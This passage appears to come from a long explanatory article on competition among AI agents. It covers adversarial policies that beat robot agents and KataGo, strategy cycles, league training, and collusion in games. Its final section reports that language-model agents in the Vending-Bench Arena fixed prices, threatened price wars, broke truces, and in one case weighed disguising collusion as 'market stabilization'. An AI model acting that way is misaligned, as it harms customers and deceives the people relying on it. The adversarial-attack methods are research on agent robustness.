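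To find out why, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a false reading of its opponent's position, fixed at a typical starting point. The runner then won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary, though the change should have made its task harder if the adversary had been blocking the way. Against the ordinary blocker, the same change raised the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent. Seeing its opponent normally helped the runner, but the adversary had learned a body position that made the runner play worse when it could see it.

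The method did not always work so well. In sumo, a robot loses if it falls over, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying on the ground. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against two others, less often than the best opponents from self-play. It did much worse still when the robots had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because the victim then observes fewer joint positions that an adversary can manipulate.

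They also retrained the runner against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. But when they froze the retrained runner and trained a new adversary against it, the new one won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Both adversaries won by interference, the first by confusing the runner and the second by physically obstructing it. A runner retrained only against the first adversary also forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker.

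### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially good at their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether stronger agents were safe, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture enemy groups by enclosing them. Players can pass when they see nothing useful to do, and the game ends when both pass.

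The adversary's network started from random values and trained on games against a frozen KataGo. Wang and colleagues began with an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which anyone with a copy of the program could do.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. KataGo's network rated passing as safe in these positions, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days, compared with more than 15,000 for KataGo.

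The first adversary's wins could be a quirk of the scoring rules, so Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, then repeated the attack. The second adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing it while KataGo failed to detect the danger. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

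KataGo's developer later added games like these to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports new attacks on two of the retrained versions. The table shows the main results from both projects. KataGo searches ahead before it moves, and the second column gives the number of search steps per move.

| Version of KataGo | Search | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
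| Original | None | Passing trick | 99.9% |
| Original, with passing restricted | None | Ring-shaped group | 100% |
| Original, with passing restricted | 4,096 | Ring-shaped group | 95.7% |
| Original | 10 million | Ring-shaped group | 72% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | New ring attack | 65% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | New ring attack | 56% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 steps of search, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. After KataGo was retrained, adversaries' win rate at that level of search fell from 95.7 to 65 per cent. The two figures come from different adversaries, so they are not a precise measure of the defence, but the ring attack seems to have become harder. It still worked against the May 2024 version, which lost more than half its games even with a much larger search. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also describes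 an adversary that instead gets KataGo to make a move that gives away two stones.

### How can a bad player beat a good one?

The adversaries that beat KataGo lose to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals. A rating based only on games against KataGo would put these adversaries above the best players in the world.

Training can produce this in rock-paper-scissors, for example. Suppose a program plays scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. An agent trained against it would learn to always play rock, which wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average reward of +0.25. No other strategy does better against this program, but anyone else could beat the agent every time by playing paper. Training never corrects this weakness because the reward comes only from games against the program.

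KataGo misjudges a type of Go position in which a ring of its stones is in danger, and an adversary can exploit this as it would exploit a player who chooses scissors too often. KataGo learned from games against itself, and two copies of the same program are unlikely to steer each other into positions that neither has learned to handle. An adversary needs to know how to reach such a position and win from there, but it doesn't need to play well elsewhere on the board. An amateur who sees that the ring is in danger saves it, and the adversary then has few other ways to win.

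The adversary's advantage came from training, which picked out the particular unfamiliar situations in which the victim failed. Gleave and colleagues compared the activity inside the victims' networks during different games and found that the adversaries produced patterns very unlike those of normal play. An opponent that moved at random also produced unusual patterns, but it won less than 1 per cent of the time in sumo and the running game, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to beat the victim.

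Game theorists call the gap that an adversary finds exploitability. In a zero-sum game it is

exploitability(π_v) = max_π u(π, π_v) − u\*,

where π_v is the victim's policy, u(π, π_v) is the average reward of an attacker that uses policy π against it, and u\* is what the attacker would earn if both sides played perfectly. If the contest is even, u\* is zero. An adversary that wins 72 per cent of its games then has an average reward of 0.72 − 0.28 = +0.44, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.44 out of a possible 1, even with 10 million steps of search. The true figure could be higher, because a better adversary might exist. A failed attack sets no upper limit, which is the same reason why AlphaStar's declining exploiters were weak evidence of a robust main agent.

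An exploiter can also play well against strong opponents. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to exploit weak opponents while remaining competitive against strong ones. The agent used a record of previous hands against the same opponent and trained against a mixture of hand-written flawed strategies, strong versions of itself from a league, and a wider selection of its past versions. The flawed strategies included overly aggressive and overly cautious play, and they never adapted.

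In Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, the new agent won about 1.0 big blind (the standard unit of betting) per hand from the flawed opponents, while an agent trained only in a league won about 0.5. The new agent also did better against flawed opponents that were not in its training set, and it stayed close to equilibrium play against strong ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands, the new agent's winnings from the flawed opponents fell by about half.

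This result comes from small games, much simpler than Go or full-scale poker. Still, it suggests that the Go adversaries played badly against people because their training didn't require them to play well, rather than because exploiting one opponent rules out competence against others.

### Does an exploiter care what happens next?

No exploiter's reward in these experiments depended on how its target later changed. The victims of Gleave and Wang's adversaries were frozen, so losing could not make them better or worse. KataGo improved because its developer chose to retrain it. A main agent in AlphaStar's league did learn from playing an exploiter's saved copy, but by then the exploiter itself had been reset to the imitation network and was training to find another flaw.

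AlphaStar scored each match separately, so losing on purpose always reduced a main exploiter's reward, and no later match could make up for it. If the exploiter's aim were instead to keep the main agents weak, it would sometimes have a reason to lose. By winning 69 per cent of its games instead of 80, it could stay below the threshold for saving a copy and keep its strategy out of the main agents' training until the timeout. Hiding a rival's weakness from it could increase an agent's reward only if that reward depended on the rival's future play, as it does in experiments that reward agents for influencing how others learn.

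The same reward did little to promote generally useful skills in exploiters. KataGo's adversary learned to capture one kind of group against one family of programs, and it would have lost easily to a club player. Finding that method took a persistent search for KataGo's weaknesses, but the method was useful only for beating KataGo.

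## Why do strategies cycle, and does cycling reward interference?

The Go adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a strategy cycle. An agent that trains against opponents in a cycle can keep finding ways to beat the latest one without becoming a better player overall. Because the agent is always learning to defeat one particular rival, it can look as if training rewards hindering others.

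### Winning every round without improving

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by plain self-play, and each new version learns the best response to the one before it. The first version always plays rock, the second paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, but the fourth is identical to the first, and training can repeat this cycle forever.

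The training record might still look like steady progress. In a milder game with the same cycle, suppose each version beats the previous one 76 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 200 Elo points. Adding up the gaps between successive versions would put the thirty-first version 6,000 points above the first, although the two play in exactly the same way.

Fictitious self-play, which draws opponents evenly from all past versions, slows the cycle. The table shows the best response at each step, starting from a version that always plays rock. For versions 4 and 7, two moves do equally well, and the table shows one of them.

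| New version | Past versions it trains against | Best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 rock | Paper | +1 |
| 3 | 1 rock, 1 paper | Paper | +0.50 |
| 4 | 1 rock, 2 paper | Scissors | +0.33 |
| 5 | 1 rock, 2 paper, 1 scissors | Scissors | +0.25 |
| 6 | 1 rock, 2 paper, 2 scissors | Scissors | +0.20 |
| 7 | 1 rock, 2 paper, 3 scissors | Rock | +0.17 |

The agent still moves from rock to paper to scissors, but it stays with each for longer and gains less from each change. Vinyals and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games the mixture of past versions approaches a Nash equilibrium. No single version does so by itself. The seventh, for example, always plays rock, so any opponent can beat it with paper.

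### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

In a transitive game, as Zhang and colleagues define it, an agent that beats B also beats every agent B beats, so the agents can be ranked. Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

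Let φ(v, w) be agent v's average reward against agent w. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating f, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In the cyclic part, every agent's wins and losses cancel out when averaged over all opponents.

For example, suppose A beats B with an average reward of 0.5, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A with an average reward of 0.2. An agent's rating is its average reward against all three agents, counting zero against itself. That gives A a rating of 0.1, B a rating of 0 and C a rating of −0.1. Subtracting the differences in rating from the results leaves the cyclic part:

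| Match | Average reward | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| B against C | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| C against A | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors with smaller payoffs. It is large enough here to mislead self-play, because an agent that plays like A can beat its latest version by switching to C, even though the switch lowers its rating from 0.1 to −0.1.

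Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest version will also beat the earlier ones. This is true in a purely transitive game, because anything that raises an agent's rating improves its results against everyone. Balduzzi and colleagues expect cycles in games where players move at the same time or can't see everything, such as rock-paper-scissors, poker and StarCraft. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction, reporting a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see the whole state of play, but warning that it can cycle in other games. Go belongs to the first group, so the adversaries' success suggests that KataGo's training was still well short of that equilibrium.

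The choice of opponents also matters. Balduzzi and colleagues tested a method that takes the agents in the equilibrium mixture and trains each one only against those it already beats or ties. This is nearly the reverse of AlphaStar's default weighting, which favours opponents that beat the learner. They argue that training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors, so a population whose agents work on their weaknesses loses variety. In two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, their method produced stronger populations than plain self-play or uniform sampling of opponents. They also warn that it can fill a population with narrow specialists if every agent has a flaw that only one trick exploits.

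### Are cycles widest at middling skill?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the amount of cycling changes with skill. It depicts a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. At the bottom are a few terrible strategies that lose to almost everything. The middle is wide because mediocre players have many different styles that counter one another. The shape narrows again at higher skill levels, as skill comes to matter more than style.

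Part of the evidence that strategies cycle is a proof that very long cycles exist in any game that lets players signal to each other before the result is settled. Each strategy in the proof uses its opening moves to encode an identity number. It then reads the opponent's number, looks up in a table whether it should win or lose, and plays to get that result. The table can specify any pattern of results, including a cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 strategies of this kind, and Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

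Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would normally play like this, because the strategies lose games on purpose. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that training leads agents into them or that the cycles become rarer at high skill.

Czarnecki and colleagues measured cycling in small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. They built about 1,000 programs per game, which searched ahead to different depths and included some that were designed to lose. They found the mixture of programs at the Nash equilibrium, set those programs aside as a group, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means that many strategies are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. In the games that people play, the groups were largest at middling skill. In Colonel Blotto, a game from the theory literature in which players divide troops among battlefields,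 the groups kept growing towards the highest skill levels.

Czarnecki and colleagues also found the shape in the results of AlphaStar's 900 or so players, but they caution that it may reflect the league rather than StarCraft. The earliest players appear to be trying to lose, because the league trained later agents to beat them but never trained the early ones to defend themselves.

A last experiment varied the number of opponents in a simple learning procedure, which kept a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available strategy that beat the rest on average. With small populations, the procedure cycled in every real game. Above a critical size, it reached the best strategies in almost every case. A single opponent was enough in an artificial, purely transitive game, but no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one.

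The Go adversaries contradict the simplest version of this picture, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it. They lose to amateurs but beat a superhuman program. A looser version compares whole groups of strategies, so it can allow individual upsets. Czarnecki and colleagues mention the risk that training finds very weak strategies that happen to beat the required opponents, and they give AlphaStar's exploiters as an example.

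The league's records fit that description. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players across the whole league, in which each player won at least 70 per cent of its games against the next. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The larger number of exploiters can explain only part of this difference. Even if main agents made up only a tenth of the players, about one cycle in 1,000 would consist entirely of main agents by chance, but the actual share was about one in 15,000.

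### Telling progress from pursuit

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep evolving merely to maintain their position, because the species around them are evolving too. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Training has Red Queen dynamics when agents continually adapt but only keep pace with rivals that are adapting too.

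This makes relative scores hard to interpret. Two agents may each win about half of their games because they are improving at the same rate, going round in a cycle, learning nothing, or colluding to share the wins. An agent's score may also rise only because its rivals have got worse. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that picking the highest score can therefore amount to picking the match with the worst opponent.

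In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller addressed the problem in work on simulated evolution. They saved the best individual from every generation and, at the end of the run, played each one against the best opponents from earlier generations. An agent that has made steady progress should beat all of them. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the seventh version produced by plain self-play always plays rock. Against versions one to six it would draw, lose, win, draw, lose and win, and this repeating pattern reveals the cycle.

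The same method helps separate an agent's improvement from its rivals' decline, because a saved opponent can't get worse. If an agent wins more often against its current rival but no more often against that rival's saved copies, the most likely explanation is that the rival has gotten worse.

Beating past opponents still doesn't guarantee success against new ones. An agent may learn to counter only the strategies it met in training, and a different training run might have produced others. This is why Vinyals and colleagues also tested their agents against the 17 strategies that they kept out of the league.

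### How much did AlphaStar forget?

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a test of this kind. They used the same setting and test opponents as in their test of exploiters, but these leagues contained only main agents. They measured the Elo each method produced, and they also measured the agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

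| Opponents during training | Elo | Win rate against the hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | about 70% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1273 | about 70% |
| Even sampling of past versions | 1143 | about 70% |

Self-play was almost as good as the mixture by Elo. A gap of 21 points predicts that the higher-rated agent scores about 53 per cent. Elo doesn't capture the difference in the last column. At a typical point in training, the self-play agent beat at least one of its past versions less than half the time, as one would expect if it was partly cycling. In a pure rock-paper-scissors cycle, that win rate would fall to zero, so StarCraft must have had a good deal of transitive skill to learn.

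Agents that trained only against past versions forgot little about how to beat old opponents, but they had much lower ratings than agents trained by self-play. Vinyals and colleagues attribute faster learning to self-play, and agents trained with both methods learned quickly and forgot little.

The full league seems to have mostly avoided cycling. At each stage, Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mixture of all the players so far was hardest to exploit, and it consisted mainly of recent players. One player, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it completely. If the league had been cycling, old players would have kept returning to the mixture.

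### Digital Red Queen

A more recent experiment explicitly rewards eliminating rivals. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, or "warriors", that run inside one simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells. The warriors take turns executing instructions, and any of them can overwrite any cell, including those that hold another warrior's code. A certain instruction stops any process that tries to execute it, so a common tactic is to scatter that instruction through memory and wait for opponents to execute it. Other warriors copy themselves widely or search for an enemy before attacking.

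The method starts with one warrior. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and edits existing ones, and a selection procedure keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type. Types differ in how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it uses. The round's champion then joins the opponents for later rounds and never changes. Selection acts only on the warriors, and the language model doesn't learn from their results.

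The score depends on staying alive while others die. A battle with N warriors has N points to give out, spread evenly over its T time steps, and the warriors still alive at each step share that step's points equally. Warrior i's fitness is

F_i = Σ_τ (N/T) × A_i(τ) / Σ_j A_j(τ),

where A_i(τ) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step τ and 0 if it is not. If everyone survives to the end, each warrior scores 1.

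Two warriors share 2 points. If one kills the other at half-time, each earns 0.5 in the first half and the survivor takes the remaining point, so the result is 1.5 against 0.5. With three warriors and one death at half-time, each earns 0.5 in the first half and the two survivors split the remaining 1.5 points, so the killer and the other survivor both finish with 1.25.

| Warriors in the battle | Victim's score | Each survivor's score | Each survivor's gain from the death |
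|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

The victim loses 0.5 points and each survivor gains 0.5/(N − 1), the same dilution that appears in the condition for spite. A warrior that kills all its opponents does not have to share the gain. With eleven warriors, killing the other ten at half-time would earn it 6 points. The cause of death does not affect the score, so a warrior gains just as much when an opponent crashes because of the opponent's own fault.

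Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors in 294 separate runs, each against a different fixed, human-written program. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human programs. A typical warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent, so most were specialists.

They then ran the full method from 96 different starting programs and varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. To look for cycles, they played the champions against each other in pairs. Increasing the history from one champion to ten cut the number of three-way cycles by 77 per cent. At every history length, warriors from later rounds also did better against 317 human-written programs that they had not trained against. One evolved warrior beat about 80 per cent of these programs.

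Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against these opponents, though their code did not. Kumar and colleagues describe this convergence as weak, visible only when they combined many runs. It still suggests that the runs were producing generally effective strategies rather than an endless series of counters to the previous champion.

### What a cycle adds to the reward

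The same scoring rule rewarded killing in Core War both when the champions often formed cycles and when cycles were much rarer. The set of opponents differed between the two cases. The comparison is not clean, because a longer history also puts more warriors into each battle and so reduces what a survivor gains from any one death. Still, most of the cycles disappeared without anyone removing the reward for killing.

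The same holds for league matches. A cycle is a pattern across a whole table of results, but the learning algorithm receives one result at a time. In the earlier example, A averages 0.5 against B, with 0.1 from the transitive part and 0.4 from the cyclic part. A would receive the same reward if all 0.5 came from the transitive part. A game can also reward interference without having cycles. Arm-wrestling between players who differ only in strength has no cycles, but a player wins only by forcing the other's arm down.

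Cycling affects which ways of winning are worth learning. If an agent faces only its latest rival, a trick that works on that rival and nobody else earns full reward, and training may discard it once the rival changes. Training against a wide range of past opponents makes such tricks less valuable, but it doesn't devalue interference that works on nearly every opponent. Raiding workers in StarCraft may be interference of this kind, since every opponent needs an economy. In Core War, a warrior can beat a single opponent only if that opponent dies first in at least some of their battles, so the warriors that did best against unfamiliar human programs also outlived the most rivals.

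## Do agents in a league collude?

In a Core War battle between three warriors, two could leave each other alone and attack the third. If they killed it halfway through the battle, each would score 1.25 instead of the 1 that every warrior gets when nobody dies, and their gain would come out of the third warrior's score.

This kind of cooperation, within a single match, is an alliance. Researchers also use "collusion" to mean match-fixing or joint stagnation. In match-fixing, agents give away points in some matches so that one member of their group ranks higher overall. In joint stagnation, two learning agents settle into easy play that never exposes either one's weaknesses, so neither improves.

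### Why two players cannot both gain

If the two players in a zero-sum match agree to change their strategies, the changes in their payoffs must add to zero, as the payoffs themselves do:

Δu_1 + Δu_2 = 0.

In a two-player zero-sum game, no agreement can make both agents better off. Two evenly matched agents average 0 whether they play honestly, draw every match or take turns losing on purpose, so AlphaStar's agents had nothing to gain by throwing matches to one another.

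The protection is weaker when a ranking adds up results from many matches. Suppose three equally good agents, A, B and C, play a round robin. On average, each wins one of its two matches. If B deliberately loses to A, then A averages 1.5 wins, B averages 0.5 and C still averages 1. Every match is still zero-sum, but A now ranks above C. B gains nothing from this unless something rewards it for A's success.

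In a three-player match, two players can both gain at the third's expense, as the suspects could in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a bystander.

### Can agents learn to form alliances?

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies whether reinforcement learning finds such alliances by itself. In Matching, one of its test games, three players each choose one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets a third of a prize of 1. Otherwise, the two who match split the prize and the third player gets nothing.

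Suppose one player always chooses the same action. The other two can shut it out by both choosing the opposite. The table shows what one of these two partners earns:

| | Partner opposes the third player | Partner matches the third player |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose the third player | 1/2 | 0 |
| Match the third player | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If two agents ally by both opposing the third player, each gets 1/2. If they play safe by both matching it, each gets 1/3. But an agent that opposes the third player while its partner matches gets nothing, and matching is at least as good as opposing whatever the partner does. In simulations, the two learners ended up matching the third player from every starting point except the alliance.

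Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. Let R be the payoff to each partner when both cooperate, P the payoff when neither does, S the payoff for cooperating alone, and T the payoff for letting the partner cooperate alone. The partners face a dilemma if R > P and R > S, and they also have a motive not to cooperate, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). In Matching, R and T are both 1/2, P is 1/3 and S is 0, so fear is the only motive not to cooperate.

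Greed undermines collusion in another of their games, Odd One Out, where the player whose action differs from the others' takes the whole prize. Against a player who always chose the same action, both learners gradually came to choose the opposite one. That player was then the odd one out in every game, so the learners earned nothing.

To see how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player and tried 11 strategies for the player who stays fixed. They found a dilemma in 54 per cent of the games. Games this small can't show how often the problem arises in a game like StarCraft.

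They also tested a longer game, Gifting, in which three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player must give one of its starting chips to a rival or throw it away. When all the starting chips are gone, whoever has received the most wins a prize of 1, split equally in a tie. If everyone throws their chips away, all three tie. If two players swap chips, they each take half the prize and the third gets nothing, but either can do better by accepting gifts and returning none.

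Over ten training runs, agents that learned independently stopped giving chips and settled for the three-way tie. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's actions. That learner gave its chips to the program, and the two shared the prize. It could therefore learn to work with a reliable partner, which two independent learners did not become for each other.

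A system of contracts did produce alliances. At each step an agent could name a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two agents made the same offer, the game forced both to carry it out. Two agents with access to contracts consistently shut out a third that lacked access. When all three had access, they competed to be in the winning pair.

A softer version gave agents six steps to keep a promise and fined them if they failed. Early in training, agents broke contracts at random and were fined, which would have taught them never to sign. Hughes and colleagues therefore made them offer contracts some of the time. The agents first signed agreements to throw chips away, and later signed agreements to exchange them.

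The reward had no term for the excluded player, who lost because the size of the prize was fixed. But the designers gave the players a way to enforce deals, and without it, competition for the prize kept them from cooperating.

### The Southampton entries

In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 223 entries in a competition for programs playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, a player cooperates by protecting the other suspect and defects by confessing. The Southampton programs opened with a pattern of five to ten moves to recognise one another. When two of them met, one cooperated in every remaining round while the other defected and collected the points. They defected against outsiders to keep the outsiders' scores down. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

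The usual scoring gives each player 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A simplified version of the competition shows how the plan works. Suppose there are one Southampton leader, 59 followers and 163 outsiders, and that the leader and the outsiders all cooperate with one another. Leaving out the opening moves, the average scores per round are:

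| What the followers do | Leader | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone, as the leader does | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Let the leader exploit them | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| Also defect against outsiders | 3.53 | 2.47 |

Half of the leader's final advantage comes from the followers' sacrifice and half from their interference with everyone else. The sacrifice is wasteful because a leader and a follower together earn 5 points a round when they could have earned 6. The plan makes sense only for a team trying to maximize its best result rather than its total.

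The random split that Oesterheld proposed for the Cooperative AI Foundation would not have prevented this. With team members in both groups, a leader in group A could still collect points from the followers it played in group B, and those followers could defect against the leader's rivals in group A.

In this case, the researchers arranged the collusion. They designed the signal, assigned the roles and accepted that most of their programs would do badly. A follower that learned from its own score would soon have abandoned its role, because it would have scored an extra point each round by defecting against the leader.

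Learning can produce match-fixing only if the reward or the selection rule makes up for the follower's loss. Designers could do this by giving every member of a team the best member's score. Population-based training might do it by accident. Its copying step would normally remove a habit of losing on purpose, because an agent with that habit ranks low. But if the leader and the follower shared the same network, and that network used the opening moves to determine which of them would lose, the habit would survive in the winner. Similarly, in biology, a sacrifice can spread if it benefits close relatives. Ranking agents by matches within the population would be enough to make this kind of match-fixing possible.

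### Can two learners hold each other back?

Agents can stagnate together without any sacrifice or signal. Researchers began to worry about this while trying to explain a success in backgammon. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a backgammon network by a very simple method. The current champion played a slightly altered copy of itself in pairs of games, with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed. If the copy won at least three games in four, the champion's 3,980 weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the copy's. The threshold rose to five games in six, and later to seven in eight, as training went on.

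After 100,000 rounds of this, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Gerald Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. Pollack and Blair thought this was about as good as the result Tesauro got in 1992, when he trained a backgammon program by self-play with reinforcement learning. They concluded that self-play and the nature of backgammon contributed more to the success than the learning algorithm did. Tesauro later tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval and found them substantially stronger than the champion, as reported in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998). So the experiment shows that a weak method can learn backgammon from self-play, but it doesn't show that the choice of method makes little difference.

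Pollack and Blair wanted to know why self-play had worked in backgammon when it had often stalled in other games. They describe learning as a second game played on top of the first, between a teacher who looks for a student's weaknesses and a student who tries to avoid being corrected. In their experiment, the altered copy is the teacher and the champion is the student. The two can settle into a pattern that leaves the champion unchanged, such as drawing every game, sticking to one narrow style, or taking turns throwing games. Pollack and Blair call such equilibria "mediocre stable states". In another 1998 paper, Sevan Ficici and Pollack use the term for an obstacle to open-ended arms races between learning populations.

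A zero-sum game doesn't rule out collusion, because the second game determines whether a network changes. Suppose the champion and all of its close variants play so that whoever moves first wins. Each pair of games then ends one-all. Every challenger wins two games in four, short of the three it needs, so the champion never changes, however badly it plays.

In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack describe how two learners could come to collude. If both steer their games towards one type of position, both get better at that type, which gives each a further reason to steer towards it. They compare the result to a secret pact, although it requires no communication or intention on either side.

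Collusion seems harder in backgammon because it has no draws and the dice keep pushing players into new positions. To find out how easily a player could lose on purpose, Pollack and Blair replayed positions from the champion's games, using 200 different sequences of dice rolls for each. As long as the two sides' pieces could still hit one another, a player's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent, so a few deliberately bad moves at the start would not reliably give the opponent a win.

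This is a hypothesis about why a run succeeded, and Pollack and Blair did not measure collusion. When their training went wrong, they found more ordinary causes. In the earliest version, a winning challenger replaced the champion outright. The networks improved quickly and then got worse, because lucky challengers displaced better champions. Later, they repeated the successful run ten times, and only one of the new networks was competitive. In the other nine runs, the number of wins a challenger needed had gone up too early. When they raised it only after more than 15 per cent of challengers were succeeding, all ten networks became competitive.

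They also trained networks against fixed opponents taken from the original run. All of these networks did worse than one that trained against its own current champion. Here, an opponent that learns made the student better, although in theory it can help a student stay mediocre.

In a zero-sum league, agents that stagnate are easy to beat for any agent that breaks the pattern, and exploiters are rewarded for doing so. AlphaStar's main agents kept improving against strategies held out of the league, which they would not have done if they had merely settled into comfortable games with one another. The copy of the league that Han and colleagues built looks more like collusion because its agents used a narrow range of units, but they attribute this to undertrained exploiters. It is hard to tell from agents' behavior whether they have stopped searching for new strategies or are protecting one another.

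### Price-fixing in the Vending-Bench Arena

Deals between agents are easier to detect when the agents write to one another. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

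The Arena tests models without training them, so their networks stay the same from game to game. Its results show how finished models behave when they compete, but cannot show that competition taught them that behavior.

The Arena is also a general-sum game, because the sellers can all end the year richer at the customers' expense if they agree to raise prices. But the instructions also make relative profit matter. *Andon Labs*, a third-party summary of the company's work for the AI developer Anthropic, quotes a version in which only the most profitable agents may continue after a year and the others will be shut down.

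Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with rivals to fix prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. When a competitor undercut the agreed price, the model threatened a price war to defend it, pointing out that it and its partner had larger reserves.

Three later rounds had quite different results. Andon Labs covers the first in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the last in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). For the July round, Inc. Russia reported the price agreements and TechFeed reported the balances.

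| Round (2026) | Models | Games | Price agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed them; Opus 4.8 accepted; GPT-5.5 never did | Fable 5 finished last |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in every game | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400; Opus 5 about $7,000; Kimi K3 about $3,200 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None | GPT-6 Sol $10,530; Opus 5.5 $8,094; Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

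The agreements in July were fragile. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle, then immediately charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price the next day, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

Price truces break down because each seller can gain by undercutting the other. For example, two sellers might compete for 100 customers who always buy the cheaper bottle. If both charge $2.15, each sells 50 bottles and makes a $32.50 profit. If one drops to $2.14, it sells all 100 and makes $64, while the other makes nothing. If both drop to $2.14, each makes $32. This is an alliance dilemma in which the motive to defect is greed, and the Arena has no binding contracts to enforce a truce. According to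 TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 price truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

Some of the models recognised what they were doing. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 ruling out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considering an agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 reasoned that the rules of the simulation seemed to allow price coordination. The models often knew that no real customers would be overcharged, so they might act differently in a real market.

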